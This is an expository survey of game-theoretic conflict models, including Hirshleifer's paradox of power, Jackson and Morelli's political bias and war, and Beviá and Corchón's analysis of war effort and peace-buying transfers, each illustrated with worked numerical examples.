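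Hirshleifer thought the paradox helps explain why political struggles redistribute income from the rich to the poor. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) later tested its predictions in the laboratory.

### When the sides are groups

Hirshleifer treats each side as a single actor. But armies and tribes consist of people who each bear the burden of their own fighting while the whole group shares the gains, so each member has a reason to let others fight. Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, added this free-riding to the model and reached the opposite conclusion about the threshold, finding that the balance between fighting and production remains stable when m is above 1, even if each member needs a high income.

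A rough calculation, simpler than Hausken's model, shows how this could happen. A lead grows at m = 1.5 because a side with twice the holdings also puts in twice the fighting effort. Suppose instead that free-riding worsens as a group grows, so that effort rises only with the square root of holdings and twice the holdings bring 1.41 times the effort. A lead of 2 to 1 then shrinks to 1.68, 1.48 and 1.34 over three rounds, and the balance is stable for any m below 2.

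In Hausken's model the balance becomes gradually easier to upset as fighting grows more decisive or more costly, and is also easier to upset when the groups fight with different efficiency or are equal in size. More decisive fighting reduces the number of groups that can survive, while costlier fighting increases it.

How well the result applies depends on how much a group can demand of its members. A state with conscription and taxes can raise soldiers almost in proportion to the territory it gains, so it behaves much like the single actor in Hirshleifer's model. A loose tribal federation cannot, so the threshold of 1 is a better guide to conflicts between strong states than between such federations.

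### What happens when rivals look ahead

In *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Appropriation*, Eggert, Itaya and Mino (2010) make a different criticism, that Hirshleifer's rounds repeat a one-shot game in which nobody weighs current income against future income.

In their own model, two or more contenders build up a common stock, such as cleared land, which wears away over time. At every moment, each contender divides its time between adding to the stock and fighting for a larger claim on it, taking the whole future into account. The society settles into "partial cooperation", in which fighting and production continue side by side. More patient contenders fight less and end up better off.

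Patience increases fighting in Hirshleifer's model. At m = 0.5, two equal sides would put a fifth of their resources into fighting if they cared only about the income from the next division, but they put in a third when they consider the long-run division. Land that a side captures strengthens it in later rounds, so a side that looks ahead has more reason to fight. Looking ahead favours production in the model of Eggert and his co-authors, because what lasts there is the jointly built stock.

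Their partial cooperation is weak evidence on whether the threshold at m = 1 is right, because they assume an exponent below 1/(n − 1) for n contenders, which means below 1 for two. Each contender also has a fixed amount of time that no rival can take, so wins cannot build on one another as they do in Hirshleifer's model.

### Many contenders

A change in the number of rivals can upset a balance even if fighting becomes no more decisive. In *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, Papazyan (2025) uses a difference-form contest to model competing family lines that accumulate power over generations. Power means anything that raises a family's chance of winning conflicts over resources, such as weapons, money for lobbying or political connections. It is costly to build, more so the faster a family builds it, and it decays without upkeep.

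Closely matched families push each other to keep building, so they stay roughly equal. A family that is far ahead or far behind has less to gain from building more, so a large gap tends to persist. With three families, two strong ones can race each other and leave the third behind, which produces an oligarchy.

Equality is stable in small societies but always fails beyond some population size, after which only dictatorships and sufficiently concentrated oligarchies last. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2025), a conference presentation, explains this by showing that incentives are strongest when a family is evenly matched with all its competitors combined.

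In the difference form, one more unit of power raises a family's chance p of winning by about a × p(1 − p), where a is the steepness. With two equal families, each has p = 0.5 and gains 0.25a, and if one moves ahead, its gain from further power falls. With ten equal families, each has p = 0.1 and gains 0.09a, but a family that reaches p = 0.3 gains 0.21a, so getting ahead increases its incentive to build more power. Rising costs and decay offset this in a small society, but not in a large one.

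Papazyan builds on a model by the economists Daron Acemoğlu and James Robinson, in which competition between a state and its society keeps the two balanced within a "narrow corridor". In Papazyan's version, the corridor narrows as the population grows and finally disappears. Papazyan offers this as an explanation for the "iron law of oligarchy", Robert Michels's 1911 claim that large groups always end up ruled by a few, and for the recent concentration of power in countries as different as the United States, Russia and India. The theorem shows that such concentration can arise without any special cause, but a match with broad trends cannot establish that it arose this way in these countries.

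Papazyan's contenders all play the same game. The computer simulation by de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues mixes fighters with people who do not choose to fight. It places 10,000 players on a square grid, each with four neighbours, and a third of them start out as each type:

- Cooperators earn 1 unit each when they meet.
- Defectors take between 1 and 2 units from an encounter with a cooperator, who gets nothing, and earn nothing from each other.
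- Fighters force a contest on every neighbour. Both stake part of their wealth, and the winner takes the loser's stake.

All players lose a tenth of their wealth in each round and then tend to copy richer neighbours.

The main simulations use the ratio form with an exponent below 1, so the poorer party to a fight gains on average and fighting narrows differences in wealth.

Fighters die out if players stake only a small fraction of their wealth. Above a critical fraction they coexist with cooperators, though their numbers fall again when the stakes become very high. Fighters also let cooperation survive at temptations to defect that would otherwise end it. But they only move wealth around and depend on cooperators to produce it. In a population of only cooperators, each player's wealth approaches 36 units. When the temptation is high enough, cooperators disappear, and the remaining players'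 combined wealth shrinks by a tenth every round.

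## Jackson and Morelli's model: when all of a country's wealth counts in the fight

Hirshleifer's rivals always fight and choose only how hard, whereas the two countries in Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* (2007) stay at peace unless one attacks. Neither chooses how much to spend on the war, because a country's whole wealth determines its chance of winning. Each country decides only whether to attack, which makes it easy to work out the wealth ratios at which war starts. Jackson and Morelli took up the choice of arms in later work.

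### The attack rule

A country with wealth w has a rival with wealth w' and would win a war against it with probability p. War costs each country a fraction C of its wealth, win or lose, and the winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. C and G add up to at most 1, so a country can't lose more than all its wealth.

If the country attacks, it expects to gain p × G × w'. It expects to lose C × w in costs and a further (1 − p) × G × w from possible defeat. It therefore attacks if

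pGw' > Cw + (1 − p)Gw.

Moving the terms with p to the left gives pG(w + w') > (C + G)w. Dividing by G(w + w') then gives

p > s(1 + C/G),

where s is the country's share of the two countries' combined wealth. A country attacks if its chance of winning exceeds its wealth share by a large enough margin to pay for the war.

Suppose the two countries own 100 and 50, C is 0.04 and G is 0.4, so C/G is 0.1. If m is 0.5, the poorer country wins with probability 0.41. It expects to take 16.6 from its rival, lose 11.7 to it and spend 2, which leaves a gain of 2.9, so it attacks. If m is 2, the richer country wins with probability 0.8. It expects to take 16, lose 8 and spend 4, so it attacks.

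C and G affect how tempting a war is only through the ratio C/G. A border war that costs each side 2% of its wealth and gives the winner a fifth of the loser's is as tempting as a total war that costs 8% and gives the winner four fifths, because C/G is 0.1 in both. The threshold calculation in the first section of this report is the special case in which the winner takes everything that the war leaves, so that G equals 1 − C.

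The rule also implies that two countries never both want to attack. Their chances of winning add up to 1, as do their wealth shares, so at most one country can have a chance of winning greater than its share of wealth.

### The wealth ratios that lead to war

As in the simpler threshold calculation, neither country attacks when m = 1, and if war cost nothing, the richer of two unequal countries would attack when m is above 1 and the poorer when m is below 1. Because war is costly, neither attacks when their wealth is close enough to equal. The table gives the wealth ratios, richer to poorer, at which one country would gain by attacking.

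| Decisiveness m | Who may attack | Ratios that lead to war, C/G = 0.1 | Ratios that lead to war, C/G = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Poorer | Above 1.2 | Above 1.5 |
| 0.5 | Poorer | Above 1.4 | Above 2.0 |
| 0.9 | Poorer | Above 3.5 | Above 11.6 |
| 1 | Neither | None | None |
| 2 | Richer | 1.26 to 8.7 | None |
| 3 | Richer | 1.11 to 9.9 | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Without limit | Richer | Any lead below 10 | Any lead below 4 |

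When m is below 1, the poorer country will attack once the wealth gap passes a certain threshold, however wide the gap becomes. As the gap widens, the poorer country has more to take and less to lose, while its chance of winning falls only slowly. At m = 0.5, a country with a hundredth of its rival's wealth still has a one in eleven chance of winning. Higher war costs raise the threshold but never remove it. Even if a war cost each side as large a fraction of its wealth as the winner takes from the loser, at m = 0.5 the poorer country would attack once its rival was about 5.8 times as rich.

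Above m = 1, a wide gap brings peace because the richer country's war costs grow with its own wealth, while the loot depends on its rival's. At m = 2, a country with 100 units has about a 99% chance of beating one with 10. With the same C and G as before, it expects to take just under 4 units, spend 4 and lose an average of 0.4 from the small chance of defeat, so it does not attack. The incentive to attack is greatest when the richer country has about 2.4 times its rival's wealth. It then holds 71% of the total and wins with probability 0.85, which is 1.21 times its share of the wealth. If C/G is above 0.21, even this ratio does not lead to war, which is why the last column shows no war at m = 2.

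Jackson and Morelli conclude from this that an empire can expand only so far. A country that keeps winning becomes so much richer than its remaining neighbours that it no longer wants to fight them, although they may come to see it as a target. This conclusion depends on war costing the attacker a fixed fraction of its own wealth. They concede that a war against a tiny country probably costs less, and reply that a conqueror would still stop eventually if every war has some minimum cost. But a great power can often defeat a small neighbour with a small part of its forces. If the war instead cost the attacker a tenth of the possible loot, the richer country at m = 2 would attack at every ratio above 1.2. The safety of very small countries is therefore the least reliable of the model's results.

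Whether m is above or below 1 in a particular war is an empirical question. De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues took the terms rich-rewarding and poor-rewarding from the economists Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, who associate rich-rewarding contests with conventional war and poor-rewarding ones with guerrilla war.

The same cut-offs explain when countries gain from alliances. Suppose m is 2, C/G is 0.1 and three countries are equally rich. No country attacks another on its own, but two that ally have twice the third's wealth and attack it. If one country is twice as rich as each of the others, it would attack either of them alone, but an alliance of the two smaller ones matches its wealth and keeps the peace. At m = 1, no country has a reason to ally.

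### When the winner takes everything

Beviá and Corchón let each country choose how much of its wealth to put into a war. The winner gets everything the two countries own, less a fraction k of their combined effort. When k is low, both countries are limited by their wealth and commit all of it. Beviá and Corchón point out that Jackson and Morelli's model amounts to this case. The war then destroys a fraction k of the total wealth, and a country attacks if (1 − k)p exceeds s, where p is its probability of winning and s is its share of the total wealth.

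As before, if k is close enough to zero, the poorer side always declares war for any m between 0 and 1, and the richer side does for any m above 1. Suppose k is 0.01 and the two sides own 70% and 30% of the total. At m = 0.5, war is worth 39% of the total to the poorer side, more than the 30% it has. At m = 2, war is worth 84% to the richer side, more than its 70%.

A difference in weapon skill can bring war even at m = 1. If the richer side has weapon skill λ, it wins with probability λ(1 − s)/(λ(1 − s) + s), where s is the poorer side's share. It attacks if this chance times 1 − k is more than 1 − s. Cancelling 1 − s on both sides leaves (1 − k)λ > λ(1 − s) + s, or

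k < s(λ − 1)/λ.

With λ = 2 and k = 0.1, the richer side attacks only if its rival has more than 20% of the combined resources. With λ = 1.25 and the same k, the threshold rises to half, which the poorer side never exceeds. A moderate advantage in skill therefore does not lead the richer side to attack when fighting is costly. Even when its advantage is larger, it leaves a much poorer rival alone because that rival has little worth taking.

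The formula holds only if both sides commit all their wealth to the fight. A richer side that was also five times as skilful would often win comfortably with less, so it would hold some back.

The same algebra applies when the poorer side fights better, if s now stands for its rival's share. With λ = 2 and k = 0.1, a side with 30% of the wealth attacks a less skilful one with 70%, because it can expect 42% of the total from war. Inequality does not protect the richer side, which fights less well and has more wealth to lose. The settled empires that Skaperdas described were in a similar position, since their raiders were poorer and better at war.

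### Buying off an attacker

War destroys wealth, so the victim always expects to lose more than the attacker expects to gain. In the example with wealth of 100 and 50 and m = 0.5, the poorer country expects to gain 2.9 from attacking and the richer one expects to lose 8.9. Any payment from the richer country between these two amounts leaves both better off than war. Two countries whose leaders share their country's interests can always avoid war with such a payment if an outside power can enforce the treaty, or if the attacker wants to keep its reputation so that others will pay it in future. Jackson and Morelli call this "unbiased peace".

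Without such a commitment, the payment has to make attacking unattractive by leaving the target poorer and the attacker with more to lose, even though it also makes the attacker stronger. In the example, the richer country would have to transfer 12.4 to bring the wealth ratio down to 1.4. It prefers war to paying more than 8.9, so war breaks out even though both leaders are fully informed and neither has a personal interest in fighting.

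Jackson and Morelli give a similar case in which the wealthier country is sure to win. It owns 25 and its rival 20, with C = 0.1 and G = 0.4. A payment of 5.5 would prevent war under a binding treaty, but without a treaty the payment would have to be 11. The poorer country will pay at most 10, which is what it would lose in a war, so war is avoidable only with a treaty.

How often transfers fail depends mostly on the cost of war. Beviá and Corchón proved that if k is close enough to zero, no transfer can prevent war at any m other than 1. Suppose k is 0.01 and the richer side has 80% of the resources. At m = 0.5, its rival stays peaceful only with at least 49% of the total. That would leave the richer side with 51%, but it expects 66% from war. Above m = 1, the poorer side has to make the transfer. At m = 2, a side with 30% would have to reduce its share to 1% before its rival preferred peace,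 but it expects 15% from fighting. When war costs more, the victim is often willing to give up as much as the attacker needs to stay peaceful.

There is little direct historical evidence of transfers preventing war, because an averted war leaves no clear trace. Jackson and Morelli cite as examples Israel's return of land to Egypt under the 1979 treaty and the iron and logistical support that Sweden gave Germany in the Second World War. Their example of a transfer that failed for lack of commitment is the Munich Agreement of 1938.

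### Leaders who gain more or risk less than their country

So far each country has decided as if it were one person. Jackson and Morelli mainly study what happens when a country's leader has different stakes from everyone else. They define political bias, B, as the leader's share of the spoils of war divided by the leader's share of the country's wealth. A leader with B = 1 is unbiased. A ruler who owns 5% of the country and would keep 15% of any loot has a bias of 3. Glory, power or better prospects of re-election can also raise a leader's bias. A leader who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

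The leader counts the gains B times over, so the attack rule becomes

p > (1 + C/G) / (1 + Bw'/w).

If two countries each have 100 units of wealth and an even chance of winning, with C = 0.1 and G = 0.4, the attacker expects to gain 20 and lose 30. A ruler who takes 15% of the gains and bears 5% of the losses expects a net gain of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and so attacks. With these numbers, any leader with a bias above 1.5 attacks.

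At m = 1, unbiased countries never fight, but a biased leader attacks if (B − 1) times the rival's share of the combined wealth exceeds C/G. The leader of the poorer country therefore needs less bias to start a war. With C/G = 0.25, a leader whose rival has 80% of the wealth attacks if B is above about 1.3, and one whose rival has 20% attacks only if B is above 2.25. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz puzzled over why weak states start or refuse to end wars they expect to lose, and Jackson and Morelli offer bias as one explanation.

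When wealth counts for more, bias leads a country to attack both poorer and richer rivals than it otherwise would. At m = 2 and C/G = 0.1, an unbiased country attacks rivals with between about a ninth and four fifths of its own wealth. With a bias of 2, the range runs from a nineteenth of its wealth to 1.8 times as much.

Some biased leaders also refuse every payment the other side would make, even under a binding treaty. In the example with two equal countries, the unbiased victim would lose 10 on average in a war and will pay up to that amount to avoid it. A ruler with a bias of 3 accepts 10, because the ruler's 15% share of it equals the 1.5 expected from war. A ruler who took 20% of the loot, with a bias of 4, would expect 2.5 from war and so need a payment of 12.5. That is more than the victim will pay, so no peaceful deal exists. These figures assume that rulers take the same share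 of a payment as of loot. If they took only 5% of a payment, war would be unavoidable above a bias of 2.

Jackson and Morelli remark that a smaller payment would be enough if it went straight to the leader. In this example, a bribe of 2.5 would have the same effect as the payment of 12.5. They add that even bribes would not prevent every war. The victim's leader matters as well. A treaty is always possible if the product of the two leaders' biases is 1 or less, so a cautious leader can offset an aggressive one.

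Winning a war also changes a leader's bias. If the ruler with 5% of the wealth and 15% of the loot wins the war in the example, the country ends up with 130 units, of which the ruler owns 8%. The ruler's bias falls from 3 to 1.9 because the ruler now has more to lose.

#### Bias and the democratic peace

Political scientists have long observed that democracies rarely fight each other. Jackson and Morelli suggest that elections and checks on power keep leaders' interests close to the public's, and that two countries with unbiased leaders can always strike a deal. Their explanation also fits democracies' tendency to win their wars against autocracies, since biased leaders enter wars with worse odds. But it assumes that democratic leaders are less biased, and it still needs binding treaties unless each country's chance of winning is proportional to its wealth. Jackson and Morelli acknowledge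 that their model cannot explain why democracies seem more likely to start wars with autocracies than the reverse.

There is good evidence that personal stakes affect decisions about war. In *No Kin In The Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017) studied votes on conscription in the US Congress between 1917 and 1974. They compared legislators who had sons of draft age with those who had daughters of the same age, since a child's sex is a matter of chance. Legislators with sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, which had average support of 58%. The average legislator was also 12.7 points more likely to support the draft a year after a son became too old for it than a year before. If legislators had opposed conscription because they learned more about the costs of war through their sons, their opposition should have lasted. On votes unrelated to the draft,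 legislators with sons were no less hawkish than the others.

McGuirk and colleagues present this as the first quasi-experimental confirmation that leaders who escape the costs of war are readier to fight. The evidence comes from a single democracy and concerns who serves in a war more than whether to start one, but it confirms the model's underlying assumption that leaders respond to what they personally have at risk.

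#### Bias when each side has secrets

Jackson and Morelli assume that both countries know the odds of winning a war. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu, 2021) studies the effect of bias when each side has private information about its strength. A mediator who has ruled out war cannot punish bluffing, so every leader will claim to be as strong as possible. Peace is therefore certain only if the disputed resource is large enough to satisfy both sides when each is as strong as it could possibly be.

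Suppose each of two countries, at its strongest, would win with probability 0.6 against a rival of unknown strength, and war costs each 0.15 of the prize. If leaders bear the full cost, each must receive 0.45, and both demands can be met. If leaders decide alone and bear only half the cost, each must receive 0.525, and no division can guarantee peace. Liu also found that audience costs, the penalties leaders face at home for backing down, do not affect whether peace can be guaranteed.

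### Why a country might choose a warlike leader

If countries cannot pay each other, citizens do best with an unbiased leader, who attacks exactly when they would want to. Binding treaties that allow payments change this, because an aggressive leader can extract money from a rival. In the table, the two equal countries from before, with 100 units each, C = 0.1 and G = 0.4, each choose a leader with a bias of 1 or 3.

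| Leaders' biases | Outcome | Country 1 has | Country 2 has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Peace without payment | 100 | 100 |
| 3 and 1 | Country 2 pays 10 | 110 | 90 |
| 3 and 3 | War | 90 on average | 90 on average |

If country 2 has an unbiased leader, country 1 gains from a warlike one. Country 2 then does no better by choosing a warlike leader too, because war would also leave it with 90. If country 1 chose a bias of 2, it would receive only 5, and country 2 would be strictly better off paying than fighting. Jackson and Morelli conclude that one country will tend to have a biased leader and the other an unbiased one, with peace between them. Both countries may also choose extreme leaders and go to war if each expects the other to choose one, but Jackson and Morelli consider this less likely.

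War becomes possible when a country has to choose its leader before it knows the stakes. Suppose that G will be either 0.4 or 0.6, and that country 1 chooses first. With a leader whose bias is 3, it receives 10 if G is 0.4 but goes to war if G is 0.6, losing 10 on average. With a leader whose bias is 2, it always has peace and receives 5 if G is 0.4 and 10 if G is 0.6. Country 1 does better on average with the more aggressive leader if G is more than 80% likely to be 0.4. Its citizens then knowingly accept up to a one-in-five chance of a war that would hurt them. Jackson and Morelli therefore suggest that transfers and enforceable treaties can indirectly cause war by giving countries a reason to choose warlike leaders.

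The argument holds only if the rival can see how biased a leader is and the country keeps that leader when the crisis comes. Krainin and Slinkman (2017), in *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, examined leaders who stay in power for a long time and bargain repeatedly. In their model, a country that can select its leader always picks one biased towards war. If power is unevenly distributed, that leader may eventually take the country to war, sometimes after a long delay. In civil wars, this means that especially disadvantaged rebel groups might choose aggressive leaders to bargain with the government.

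## Beviá and Corchón's model: when each country chooses its war effort

Jackson and Morelli assume that a country's whole wealth counts in the fight. Under that assumption, neither country gains from attacking when m = 1, however unequal the two are. Beviá and Corchón instead let each country choose how much of its wealth to commit. A poor country may then attack a rich one even when m = 1, because the rich country does not find it worthwhile to arm as heavily as it could.

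### The order of moves

Two sides know everything about each other and care only about how much they expect to end up with. The game has four stages:

1. Either side may give the other part of its resources. Nothing binds the recipient to keep the peace.
2. Both sides decide at the same time whether to declare war. A single declaration is enough to start one.
3. If neither declares war, each keeps what it now holds and the game ends. Otherwise each side chooses its war effort, which cannot exceed what it owns, because nobody will lend to it.
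4. The ratio form determines each side's chance of winning. The winner takes everything the two sides own, apart from a fraction k of their combined effort, which is lost.

The fraction k is the cost of effort. The winner recovers everything both sides put into the war if k = 0, and none of it if k = 1. Beviá and Corchón compare this winner-take-all war to what Clausewitz called absolute war.

To solve the game, they start from the efforts and work back to the transfer.

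### Efforts and payoffs when m = 1

Let V be the total resources of the two sides. At m = 1, side 1 wins with probability e1/(e1 + e2), and the winner's prize is V − k(e1 + e2). Multiplying the two gives side 1's expected payoff from war:

V × e1/(e1 + e2) − k × e1.

Each side therefore pays, on average, for its own effort at a price of k per unit. Side 1 does best by adding effort until the last unit gains it no more than k, which happens when

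e1 + e2 = √(V × e2/k).

If both sides have enough resources, each commits V/(4k), wins half the time and expects a quarter of V. Otherwise one or both are constrained. Neither side is constrained if the poorer side's share of the total, s, is at least 1/(4k), and both are if s is above k. In all other cases only the poorer side is. The table gives an example of each case, with 100 units in total.

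| Who is constrained | k | Richer and poorer side own | They commit | Winner takes | War is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8 | 60 and 40 | 31 and 31 | 50 | 25 and 25 |
| Both | 0.2 | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 | 80 | 56 and 24 |
| Only the poorer | 0.5 | 85 and 15 | 39.8 and 15 | 72.6 | 52.7 and 19.9 |

In the first two examples, both sides lose from war, and this is true in general. If each side has enough resources to commit V/(4k), each already owns at least a quarter of the total, and war is worth only a quarter of the total to each. If both commit everything, war is worth only 1 − k times what each already owns.

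In the last example the poorer side owns 15 and expects 19.9 from war, so it attacks.

### When the poorer side attacks

If only the poorer side is constrained, it commits its whole share s and the combined effort is √(s/k) of the total. The poorer side's chance of winning is s divided by this, which is √(ks). The war also destroys a fraction k of the effort, which again comes to √(ks) of the total. So war is worth √(ks) × (1 − √(ks)) to the poorer side, and it attacks if

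√(ks) − ks > s.

Dividing by √s and rearranging gives √s < √k/(1 + k), or

s < k/(1 + k)².

The richer side then has more than (1 + k + k²)/k times its rival's resources. This threshold is 3 at k = 1 and 3.5 at k = 0.5.

When only the poorer side is constrained, the richer side never attacks. It would gain from war only if s were above 4k/(1 + k)², but in this case s is always below k, which is never more than 4k/(1 + k)².

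In the example with k = 0.5, the poorer side's share of resources is 0.15, below the threshold of 0.222. The poorer side wins with probability 0.27, and the winner takes 72.6 units. Given what its rival commits, the poorer side would like to commit about 49 units, but it has only 15.

The threshold rises with k, so, counterintuitively, more pairs of rivals go to war when effort is more costly. This happens because only the richer side responds to the cost. The poorer side wants more arms than its resources allow, so it commits everything at any k. If k rises from 0.25 to 1 in the example, the richer side reduces its effort from 62 units to 24, and its rival's chance of winning doubles from 19% to 39%. The poorer side's expected payoff from war rises from 15.6 to 23.7, even though the war destroys 39 units instead of 19.

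This result concerns only the loss of resources that the two sides commit to fighting. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, describe war in this model as non-destructive, because it does no damage to anything else the sides own. Suppose the war in the example also destroyed a quarter of what the winner would take. Both sides would choose the same efforts as before, but war would be worth 14.9 to the poorer side, less than the 15 it has, so it would stay at peace. Damage to cities can therefore deter the poorer side even when the loss of expensive equipment would not.

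Beviá and Corchón see their result as an answer to Clausewitz's puzzle about why weak states start wars, which Jackson and Morelli explained by leaders' bias. They cite Adam Smith's remark that a nation made wealthy by its industry is the most likely to be attacked. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, discuss a similar claim by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, that weak states may attack stronger ones to seize resource-rich land when offence has the advantage, as he thinks Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. Monteiro and Debs object that such arguments do not explain why a weak state would choose a costly war over peace. In Beviá and Corchón's model, the weak state chooses war because it has little to lose and its rival will not arm to the limit.

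The poorer side's attack depends on a ruler who is willing to gamble. In the example, that side gives up a certain 15 units for a 27% chance of 72.6 and a 73% chance of nothing. If rulers instead judged an outcome by the square root of what they hold, so that 100 units were only twice as good as 25, the poorer side would never attack at m = 1, whatever the value of k. Beviá and Corchón list risk aversion among the extensions still to be studied.

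### Buying peace

The richer side can prevent the attack by transferring enough to raise its rival's share to the threshold. In the example this takes 7.2 units, leaving the two sides with 77.8 and 22.2. War would have left them with 52.7 and 19.9 on average, so both gain from the transfer. The transfer saves the 27.4 units that war would have destroyed, and the richer side keeps about 25 of them.

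Under an enforceable treaty, a transfer of 4.9 units would have been enough for peace, because it would raise the poorer side's holdings to the 19.9 it expects from war. Without a treaty, the poorer side could use those units to arm, so war would be worth 21.6 to it, more than the 19.9 it would hold in peace. The full transfer of 7.2 raises its chance of winning a war from 27% to 33%, but also gives it enough to lose that it stays at peace.

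Beviá and Corchón mention that a rich country could destroy some of its own resources if its rival could not accept a gift. It would lose much more this way than by giving. In the example, the richer side would have to destroy 32.5 units to bring its rival's share up to 22.2%. That would leave it with 52.5, slightly less than it expects from war, so it would rather fight. If the two owned 80 and 20, it would have to destroy only 10 units and would gain by doing so.

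A transfer fails when the poorer side is so poor that reaching the threshold costs the richer side more than war would. Suppose k is 0.5 and the two sides own 98 and 2. The poorer side expects 9 from war and the richer side expects 81. Any enforceable payment between 7 and 17 would leave both better off than fighting. Without enforcement, the richer side would have to pay 20.2 to reach the threshold, leaving it with 77.8, so it accepts war.

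The table gives both limits for several values of k.

| Cost of effort k | Poorer side attacks if its share is below | Richer side then has more than | No transfer prevents war if the poorer share is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.3% | 11.1 times as much | 1.8% |
| 0.25 | 16.0% | 5.3 times as much | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 22.2% | 3.5 times as much | 2.8% |
| 0.75 | 24.5% | 3.1 times as much | 2.3% |
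| 1 | 25.0% | 3 times as much | 1.8% |

The last column peaks at 2.9% when k is about 0.36. A transfer can therefore prevent any war of this kind unless one side is more than 33 times as rich as the other, as the lecture *War Over an Internal Prize* points out.

Beviá and Corchón conclude that impoverishing a poor rival further may be unwise because it can make war unstoppable. At k = 0.5, a side with 3% of the resources will accept a price that its rival is willing to pay, but a side with 2% will not. In *Contests, Institutions, Wars, and Economic Success* (2024), they suggest that transfers from wealthy to less developed countries may encourage peace even where nobody can enforce an agreement.

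To estimate how often transfers help, Beviá and Corchón treat every combination of k between 0 and 1 and a poorer side's share of the combined resources between 0 and one half as equally likely. War then breaks out in a fraction 0.386 of cases without transfers and 0.046 with them. These figures are areas on a chart, not data on actual countries, and they depend heavily on the assumption that very unequal pairs are no more common than nearly equal ones. If the poorer side always had less than 10% of the combined resources, as when a great power faces a small neighbour, the same calculation would give 0.94 without transfers and 0.23 with them, so transfers would still prevent most of the wars.

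### When effort counts for less

When m is below 1, the poorer side can attack even if neither side's resources limit its effort. Each side then commits a fraction m/(2k(1 + m)) of the total resources to war, and each side's payoff from war is 1/(2(1 + m)) of the total. This payoff is a quarter at m = 1 and rises towards a half as m falls. The poorer side attacks if its share of the total is smaller than this payoff but large enough to cover its preferred effort, which is possible only if m is below k.

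Suppose m = 0.25 and k = 0.5, and the two sides own 70 and 30 of 100 units. Each commits 20 units, the war destroys 20 in all, and the winner takes the remaining 80. Each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 units from war. The poorer side attacks because 40 is more than the 30 it has in peace.

A transfer always prevents this kind of war. If the richer side hands over 10 units, the poorer side owns 40 and no longer gains from fighting. The richer side keeps 60, more than the 40 it would have expected from war. No commitment problem arises, because neither side's effort depends on what it owns. The poorer side already had all the arms it wanted, so the transfer doesn't make it any stronger, and a treaty would not have reduced the amount needed.

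As m approaches zero, both sides commit almost nothing to the war and it becomes a coin toss for everything, so even a side that is only slightly poorer wants to fight. Beviá and Corchón describe the transfer as a costless lottery that leaves both sides better off, since it gives the poorer side the average value of the toss without any spending on war.

If the poorer side is constrained, a lower m makes it more dangerous in another way, by raising its chance of winning. In the example with 85 and 15 units and k = 0.5, reducing m from 1 to 0.5 raises that chance from 27% to 41%, and war becomes worth 31 units to the poorer side. The richer side now has to transfer about 18 units to keep the peace, which leaves it with 67 instead of the 45 it would expect from war. In a 2008 version of their paper, Beviá and Corchón show that the richer side never attacks in this situation either, as long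 as m is no more than 1 and the two sides are equally skilful.

The remaining case, in which both sides commit everything and m differs from 1, is the one Jackson and Morelli's model covers.

### When the richer side fights better

Beviá and Corchón assume that any advantage in weapon skill belongs to the richer side, since countries that are good at producing wealth are often good at producing weapons. At m = 1, if neither side is constrained, the richer side does not attack even with a very large advantage. It wins with probability √λ/(1 + √λ), which is two thirds at λ = 4. Whatever λ is, the two war efforts together use up half of the total resources, so the richer side expects at most half of the total from war, and it already owns more than half.

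Suppose k = 0.9, λ = 4 and the two sides own 60 and 40 units. If they fight, the richer side commits 18.5 units and the poorer side 37. War is then worth 33.3 to the richer side and 16.7 to the poorer one, less than each already owns, so both prefer peace.

The result changes if the poorer side is the better fighter, though the same formulas apply with the labels exchanged. At λ = 4 and k = 0.9, the poorer side expects a third of the total from war, so it attacks if it owns between 18.5% and 33.3%. Below 18.5%, its resources limit its war effort.

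If both sides are constrained, a richer side that is also more skilful may attack unless the poorer side gives it some resources. At λ = 2 and k = 0.1, the richer side does not attack a rival with 20% of the resources or less, so a rival with 30% can secure peace by giving away a third of what it owns. If total resources are 100, the poorer side then keeps 20 instead of an expected 16 from war, and the richer side has 80 instead of an expected 74.

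Beviá and Corchón state a condition under which such a payment is always possible, but the condition also holds in some cases where it is not. If k is 0.05 in this example, the condition holds, yet the poorer side would have to reduce its share to 10% and would refuse because war is worth 17% to it. Their proof relies on an equation having at most one positive solution, but for these values it has two. When war costs little, transfers fail here just as they do when m differs from 1.

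### Two periods

One-shot games exaggerate some incentives, so Beviá and Corchón also solve a two-period version. Each side receives the same resources in both periods and cannot save or borrow. A side that wins a war in the first period also takes its rival's second-period resources. The prize is therefore about twice as large as in the one-period game, but neither side can commit more resources to the war.

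In the example with 85 and 15 units per period and k = 0.5, the richer side would commit 62 units to a first-period war instead of 40. That war would be worth 31.2 to the poorer side. If the poorer side waits, it keeps 15 now and receives a transfer in the second period that brings its holdings in that period to 22.2, for a total of 37.2. It therefore stays at peace in the first period without a transfer, because it expects one in the second, when the richer side will have an incentive to make it.

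In general, war breaks out in the two-period game if and only if it would in the one-period game. If the poorer side is too poor for a transfer to work, it attacks in the first period, except when k is below about 0.11, where it may wait for the second.

This is a mild test because, although the winner of a first-period war takes the loser's later income, neither side can use a peaceful first period to build up arms or wealth for the second, so neither has to fear that the other will grow stronger.

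### Arming in secret

All these results assume that neither side can secretly arm after both have chosen peace. Beviá and Corchón concede that transfers would be useless if one side could secretly arm and win at no cost. Under the ratio form, a side that armed secretly could win at almost no cost. Garfinkel and Syropoulos instead have each side arm and declare war in a single move, which tends to narrow the range of resource shares at which an unarmed peace can hold.

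Beviá and Corchón reply that a transfer works by raising the attacker's opportunity cost, whatever the order of moves. They support this with a second example in which only the poorer side can attack and the efforts are fixed in advance. Suppose the two sides own 80 and 20, and an attack costs each side 5 and succeeds with probability 0.4. By their formula, the attack is worth 33 to the poorer side, so a transfer of 13 prevents it. The richer side then keeps 67, compared with an average of 45 if it were attacked.

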